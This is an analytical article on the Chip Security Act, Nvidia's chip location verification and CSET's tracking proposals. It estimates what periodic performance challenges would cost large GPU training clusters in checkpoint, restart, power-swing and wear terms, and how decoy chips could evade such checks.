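Nvidia's requirement applies only to some of its own customers, whereas the Chip Security Act would impose a legal duty on exports of advanced chips in general. Its sponsors introduced the bill in May 2025, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The duty would apply only as far as is practicable, with techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and periodic on-site audits would count.

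That standard concerns diversion and nothing else. A broken accelerator in the approved building would satisfy it.

Supporters present this flexibility as a strength. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that the option of audits protects data centres that are cut off from the internet and so could not answer a ping. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues from a conservative position that companies could choose the method that suits them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, instead reads the text as leaving that choice to the Commerce Department. The CAIS Action Fund also responds to critics who fear surveillance, saying that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

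Supporters think the checks would be useful even if they could be evaded. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure check would give BIS an early sign of suspicious activity, helping it direct its few investigators. Rehman supports the aim but thinks the text is too weak, because "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance.

The industry has objected from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade bodies wrote a letter calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a feasibility review first. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Transformer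 also describes a commercial worry that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The United States would then lose both the sale and the ability to check.

In November 2026, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's private view. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the remark. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his word alone is weak evidence. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require overseas customers to use a tool that verifies identity and location, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such checks may be infeasible.

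The association's objection is still partly valid for older chips, because a mandate that covered Hopper would require more than Fleet Intelligence can now attest. It is also fair to call any location check "untested" against an operator who is trying hard to beat it. But "infeasible" seems a weak objection to a basic location check on new chips.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In July, lawmakers had moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China objected to the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the addition. He had not signalled support before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip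 Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and the final text was not yet public.

According to Faisal, the Commerce Department could require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If either is enough, a system in which operators report their own stock might satisfy the law while giving a verifier no more than the unsigned part of Fleet Intelligence does. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

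### Pings backed by inspections

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) compares options for tracking chips by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET favours a central system of pings from landmark servers, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It rates pings as more robust than inventory tools, other ways of locating a chip, and inspections by video or mail. Pings also cost less than physical inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows.

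CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a price that is feasible but "non-trivial". It also warns that the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

Two of its recommendations are relevant to Fleet Intelligence. The first is that a single body should know where each chip is supposed to be and verify its location, even after the chip changes hands. This would deal with the shell companies, because someone would be held responsible for any chip that never responded. Nvidia's requirement covers only the neoclouds that buy from it or its partners, so a resold chip may no longer be tracked.

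The second is that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, should run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia makes the chip, certifies the key, writes the reference values, runs the attestation service and sells to the customer being checked. BIS can tolerate some of this overlap because it has legal power over Nvidia, but neither side of a treaty between rival states would want an American company to decide whether a Chinese data centre had passed.

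CSET would let each company choose its method at first, and have BIS decide after a trial period whether to require a specific method. On that view, Fleet Intelligence is a reasonable first attempt, and its results against real operators will be more useful than arguments about feasibility.

### Do inspections make performance tests unnecessary?

CSET's combination of signed pings and inspections suggests an objection to testing an accelerator's speed at all. Export enforcement needs to know where the chip is, and the pings and inspections can establish that. A performance test would interrupt revenue-generating work to collect information that BIS has not asked for. Avellar and Grunewald add that a mechanism can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

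This objection is mostly right for new chips and moderately determined smugglers, because extracting a key from a Blackwell GPU is much harder than peeling off a label.

The ping is less useful if the key may have been copied off the chip, which is the case that worries Tee and Happel. A decoy with a copied key answers the ping from the right building, so inspectors have no reason to visit. The verifier would have to send inspectors at random, and Avellar and Grunewald consider inspections too costly and labour-intensive for routine use. If an operator has replaced 100 chips out of 10,000 with decoys, an inspector who examines 50 chips at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding a decoy, and needs to examine about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, now that AI can generate the footage. A timed workload sent to all 10,000 chips at once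 would test every decoy.

Inspectors also need to run a test on site, because a dummy server with a copied key inside would pass a signature check. An inspector could choose a nonce on the spot, start a short challenge workload and watch for the reply, which would expose the dummy within seconds.

Finally, the objection holds only for a verifier who cares about location alone. A customer paying for computing capacity, or a treaty verifier counting it, learns very little about that capacity from a genuine key in the right place.

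## The cost of periodic checks to a training cluster

In a training cluster, the cost of a performance test can spread far beyond the chips under test, because thousands of GPUs wait for each other and a test of a single server can leave all the others idle. The cost depends on the pause in which the job saves its state, the test itself, the restart, and how often the check comes round:

lost share = (pause + test + restart) / interval between checks

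### Weekly diagnostics and a daily three-second test

Our example is a cluster of 16,384 H100s in 2,048 servers, all working on one job, which is the size of cluster Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 language model. All the servers can run DCGM at once, so Nvidia's time limits for one eight-GPU server also apply to the whole cluster: 10.5 minutes for level 2, 35 minutes for level 3 and 135 minutes for level 4. A week has 10,080 minutes. The table adds ten minutes for pausing and restarting the job, and compares the weekly runs with a daily three-second challenge.

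| Check | Lost to the test alone | Lost with a ten-minute stop | Yearly cost with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGM level 2, weekly | 0.10% | 0.20% | $0.8 million |
| DCGM level 3, weekly | 0.35% | 0.45% | $1.8 million |
| DCGM level 4, weekly | 1.3% | 1.4% | $5.7 million |
| Three-second test, daily | 0.0035% | 0.70% | $2.7 million |

The costs assume a price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, which EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives for actual rentals in mid-October. At that price, renting the whole cluster for a year would cost about $393 million. One 35-minute run uses about 9,600 GPU-hours, which would cost about $26,000.

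The median advertised price that week was $3.53, while SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year contracts at $2.35 by March 2026. Newer chips cost far more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $9.52 an hour for a B200 in late November. At that price, a 35-minute run on 16,384 chips would cost $91,000.

The daily three-second test loses more time than the weekly 35-minute diagnostic if each test requires a ten-minute stop. If the job can keep running, the daily test costs about $14,000 a year instead of $2.7 million. A verifier who wants frequent checks should therefore work on avoiding the stop before it tries to shorten the test. (The formula leaves out any memory that a residency test keeps reserved between checks.)

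### How long a stop takes

A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state that it can resume from. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes jobs at Meta that save a checkpoint every 100 steps, with each step taking about 20 seconds. If a verifier stopped such a job without warning, the operator would lose the work done since the last checkpoint, which would average about 17 minutes.

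Giving the operator a little notice avoids most of that loss. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, found that saving a checkpoint on 16,384 GPUs blocked training for 13 seconds with widely used software and 0.02 seconds with their own. Half a minute's notice, given without revealing the nonce, would let an honest operator finish a step and save a checkpoint, but would not give a dishonest one enough time to fetch a chip from another site.

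Restarting takes longer than saving. On the same 16,384 GPUs, Wan and colleagues took 768 seconds to resume a job when they released all the machines and requested them again, but 65 seconds when they restarted it in place. A check does not normally change which machines the job uses, so it could use the faster method. A 13-second save, a three-second test and a 65-second restart would stop the job for 81 seconds. Doing this once a day would take up 0.09 per cent of the cluster's time, which costs about $370,000 a year.

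Some clusters would take longer. Salpekar and colleagues found that the first step after a restart can last several minutes because the software must prepare data and compile code. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that a cluster of 504 B200s used only 21.5 per cent of its storage system's maximum read speed when loading checkpoints during restarts. Setting up the connections between GPUs also takes longer in larger clusters. In Meta's experiments, it took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger size took up to ten minutes, even after much work to shorten it, so ten minutes is a cautious allowance for the smaller cluster.

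A short test might not need a restart. The training program could pause between two steps, run the challenge and continue, with the model still in GPU memory. Two 16-bit matrices with 8,192 rows and their product take up about 400 MB, which should often fit beside the model. A daily three-second pause would lengthen one 20-second step by 15 per cent.

A test that fills the GPU's memory would first have to move the model out. Salpekar and colleagues report that a GPU takes about 60 milliseconds to fetch 1 GB from the host's memory, so moving 80 GB should take about five seconds each way. DCGM cannot run this way because it requires exclusive use of the GPU. The operator would have to build the challenge into its training software or accept the verifier's code in that software.

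### The interruptions that clusters already have

Training jobs already stop far more often than any of these checks would stop them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, or 8.6 a day. Of these, 47 were planned, for work such as firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. A daily check that stopped the job would have added 12 per cent to the number of interruptions, and a weekly check would have added less than 2 per cent.

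Operators have since reduced the losses. Salpekar and colleagues describe a later job on about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 unexpected ones in the Llama 3 run if its servers held eight GPUs each. ByteDance reached 97 per cent in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. As operators cut their other losses, checks account for a larger share of the lost time. A daily ten-minute stop for checks would add almost a quarter to the 3 per cent of time that ByteDance lost.

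The largest clusters have less time to spare for checks. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. If every recovery stopped the whole job for ten minutes, only 44 per cent of the time would go to training. Dividing the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, groups of GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model, raises the estimate to 80 per cent, because the other replicas keep training when one fails.

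### The checks that clusters already run

Much of the routine checking in these clusters puts no load on the GPUs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two research clusters where Meta checks every server every five minutes and can also run checks before and after each job. The checks look for problems such as memory errors, broken links and missing storage. Meta tuned them so that fewer than 1 per cent of successful jobs have a failed check. ByteDance inspects some components as often as every two seconds. These inspections read what the machine reports about itself, so they use almost no computing time, but they prove nothing to an outsider.

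Meta also runs test computations on its hardware to find silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) compares two approaches. Fleetscanner tests machines that are out of service for maintenance, and Ripple runs very short tests alongside live workloads.

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
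|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 68 million since it began | 2.5 billion a month |
| Total testing time | 4 billion seconds since it began | 100 million seconds a month |
| Average test | 59 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Share of known faults found | 93% | 77% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | About 15 days |

The fault figures come from one family of defects in ordinary processors (CPUs), not GPUs. Meta (2025) has since said that it uses both tools on its AI and non-AI hardware, and Fleetscanner now covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.

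Fleetscanner's tests averaged about 110 million seconds a month over the roughly three years of the study, close to Ripple's total. Fleetscanner's overhead is high because each machine must first be cleared of work. Meta avoids much of this overhead by adding the tests to firmware upgrades, repairs and other occasions when the machine is already empty. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) also considers testing each machine on a fixed timer, for example every 15 days, and finds the overhead high because the timer forces working machines out of service.

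Both approaches have drawbacks for a verifier. Ripple's tests are too short to time over the internet. In 0.04 seconds an H100 can do at most about 36 multiplications of matrices with 8,192 rows, and ordinary network delay could hide the difference between an H100 and a slower chip. Live work on the same GPU would also slow the test by an unpredictable amount. Fleetscanner's approach allows a long test on an idle machine, but the operator schedules maintenance and so knows when the test is coming.

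### Testing when the machines are idle anyway

Unexpected failures are better times to test. When one server fails in a synchronous job, the rest wait while the operator finds the fault and restarts. A three-second challenge to every waiting GPU would lengthen the stop by only three seconds. At Llama 3's rate of 8.6 interruptions a day, testing at every one would take 26 seconds a day, or 0.03 per cent of the time. An operator could delay reporting a failure until absent chips were back, so the verifier would need to learn of each failure at once and should also test at times it chooses itself.

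After a failure, operators already test the suspect machines more heavily. ByteDance runs Nvidia's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD), then tests the links between GPUs. If a job has produced invalid numbers and these tests find nothing, ByteDance runs one training step with fixed weights and inputs on every machine and compares the results bit by bit. If the inputs were generated from a nonce, this last test would be close to a challenge workload.

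Spare machines can take much longer tests because testing them does not delay a job. Wan and colleagues keep four spares for a job on 1,024 machines, and each checks itself before it goes into standby. Four spares are only 0.4 per cent of the cluster, but the operator could test the other machines by rotating them through standby. If it swapped four machines at each interruption, and interruptions came as often as in the Llama 3 run, every machine would serve as a spare within about 30 days. The swaps would add some work to each restart, but the cluster would not have to stop for the long tests. A method such as SuperBench's test selection could shorten the tests.

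The verifier could also test a random sample of servers, as with on-site inspections. If 1 per cent of the servers are decoys, testing about 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At ten servers a day, this takes a month. A 35-minute test of 300 servers uses 1,400 GPU-hours, compared with 9,600 GPU-hours for all 2,048 servers.

Testing only a sample of machines saves computing time only if the others can keep working. In a single synchronous job they can't, so the verifier might as well test all of them while they wait. Sampling suits clusters that run many separate jobs. In Meta's research clusters, for example, jobs on about 4,000 GPUs used only 12 per cent of the computing time.

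Dividing a job into replicas reduces the time lost to testing a sample of the chips, but not to testing all of them. Salpekar and colleagues found that, in a job on 98,000 GPUs, losing and recovering one replica stalled the others for about three minutes. Taking 16 replicas out in turn might therefore stall the job for 48 minutes in total, compared with ten minutes for stopping the whole job once. The stalls would be somewhat shorter in a planned test, since the software would not need a minute to detect that a replica had gone.

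### One real machine that answers for many

Spreading tests over time lets a decoy server get its answers from a genuine one, which is a more serious weakness than the computing time the tests take. Suppose that 20 of the 2,048 servers are decoys and the verifier tests one server at a time. A decoy that receives a nonce can pass it to a genuine server in the same building and return that server's answer as its own. One genuine server could answer for all 20 decoys, and the chance of detection would fall from 95 per cent to zero.

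Testing 300 servers at once hardly helps, because the sample would include only three decoys on average, and the operator could redirect their challenges to any of more than 1,700 untested genuine servers. Sampling therefore catches missing or broken machines only if the operator cannot redirect challenges. Firmware that signs only the chip's own results would restore most of sampling's value, because the operator would have to extract keys before redirecting challenges.

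Without such firmware, the verifier has to challenge every declared chip at the same time, so that the operator needs an undeclared chip for each decoy. The challenge has to include neighbouring data centres, because their chips could otherwise answer for each other.

The time limit must also be less than twice the time a genuine chip needs, or a fast chip could answer for itself and then for a decoy. H100 clock speeds at Meta vary enough that a single limit loose enough for every chip would give the fastest ones time to answer twice. If each limit were set from the chip's own enrolment baseline, this trick would work only for decoys posing as the very slowest chips.

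Testing one server in a synchronous job stops the whole job, just as testing all of them at once does. Simultaneous testing therefore causes extra disruption mainly for operators who run many independent jobs and could otherwise test a few machines at a time.

### Power swings

When thousands of GPUs stop together, their electricity demand drops suddenly. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power falls by about 80 per cent within milliseconds when it stops computing to communicate. For 16,384 H100s at 700 W each, that is about 9 MW. Testing all the GPUs at once could cause several such swings, as power falls when training pauses, rises when the test starts, falls when it ends and rises again when training resumes.

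Training already causes such power swings constantly, however. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes swings of tens of megawatts when all the GPUs wait for a checkpoint or for each other. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) studies how slow, repeated swings can set off oscillations in the power grid. A few extra swings a day should matter little to a cluster that already handles those from training, as long as the verifier does not repeat the test in a steady rhythm. They could matter more in a data centre whose many separate jobs normally even out its demand.

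Drawing too much power could be a bigger problem than sudden changes in power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes how Meta fitted about 83,000 GB200s into a 150 MW data centre. Each GPU can draw 1,200 W, but Meta planned for 960 W and later allowed 1,020 W, because more chips at lower power do more work in total. Meta's plans also assume that the parts of a rack will not all reach peak power at once, but a stress test on every server tries to make them do roughly that.

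Circuit breakers tolerate short overloads. Ardestani and colleagues report that a main switchboard may trip after 60 seconds at 15 per cent above its limit, so a three-second test is safe but a DCGM run might not be. Meta's control software acts before a breaker would trip. It averages the power over seven seconds and lowers the GPUs' power limits when a switchboard or panel nears 97 per cent of its capacity. A longer test could therefore slow an honest operator's chips partway through and make them miss the time limit. The verifier also has to know which power limit is in force. Ardestani and colleagues project that lowering it from 1,200 W to 900 W would reduce a GB200's training performance by 12 per cent.

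Meta smooths the swings in power demand during training by running dummy computations whenever the real work pauses. These can draw almost 800 W per GPU and slow training by less than 3 per cent. Operators therefore already lose more training time to steadying their power demand than they would to any of the checks in the first table. The same dummy computations could fill the gaps before and after a test.

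The verifier could also stagger the start so that power rises gradually. If the test takes three seconds and the groups of servers start at different times within a two-second window, a chip in the first group still finishes too late to run the test again in place of a chip in the last group. To prevent this substitution, the stagger plus the time limit must be less than twice the test's length.

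### Wear, and the faults that tests find

A three-second stress test every day adds 18 minutes of heavy load a year, and a weekly 35-minute run adds about 30 hours. A GPU that trains models already works at high load for some 8,000 hours a year, so neither test should wear it out noticeably sooner. The extra load would matter more for chips that are usually idle.

Dixit and colleagues ran the same computation on one device every day for six months before it began to give wrong answers. They attributed the fault to ageing. A chip that passes at enrolment can therefore develop a fault later, though the experiment does not show whether the tests contributed. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) describes a fleet in which a few days of tests after installation found 12 per cent of the defective machines and later tests found another 29 per cent.

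Diagnostic software can also slow training by changing GPU settings. At ByteDance, running Nvidia's EUD removed a setting that had fixed the GPUs' clock speed, and training slowed until engineers found the cause.

For an honest operator, finding faults offsets some of the cost of the checks. Meta estimates that silent corruption affects about one device in a thousand, which would mean 16 GPUs in the example cluster. These faults are hard to trace because one GPU's wrong numbers spread to all the others. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, invalid numbers and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations lasting from several hours to several days. Kokolis and colleagues cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14 to 4 per cent by removing machines that failed repeatedly.

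A verifier's challenge could find some of these faults because it uses new random inputs each time. Silent errors often appear only with particular numbers, so Meta recommends frequent tests with random data. But no test finds all of these errors. EUD detects about 70 per cent of the silent corruption at ByteDance, and a three-second matrix multiplication would probably detect less.

A rough comparison suggests that daily checks can pay for themselves only if they are short. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in the 54-day Llama 3 run to silent corruption, or one every nine days. ByteDance took an average of 71 minutes to resolve failures that produce invalid numbers, a common sign of silent corruption. Leaving 16,384 H100s idle for that long costs about $53,000, or $5,900 a day when spread over nine days. A daily check that stops the cluster for 81 seconds costs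 about $1,000, so it would break even if it prevented a sixth of these failures. A ten-minute daily check costs $7,500 and would lose money even if it prevented all of them.
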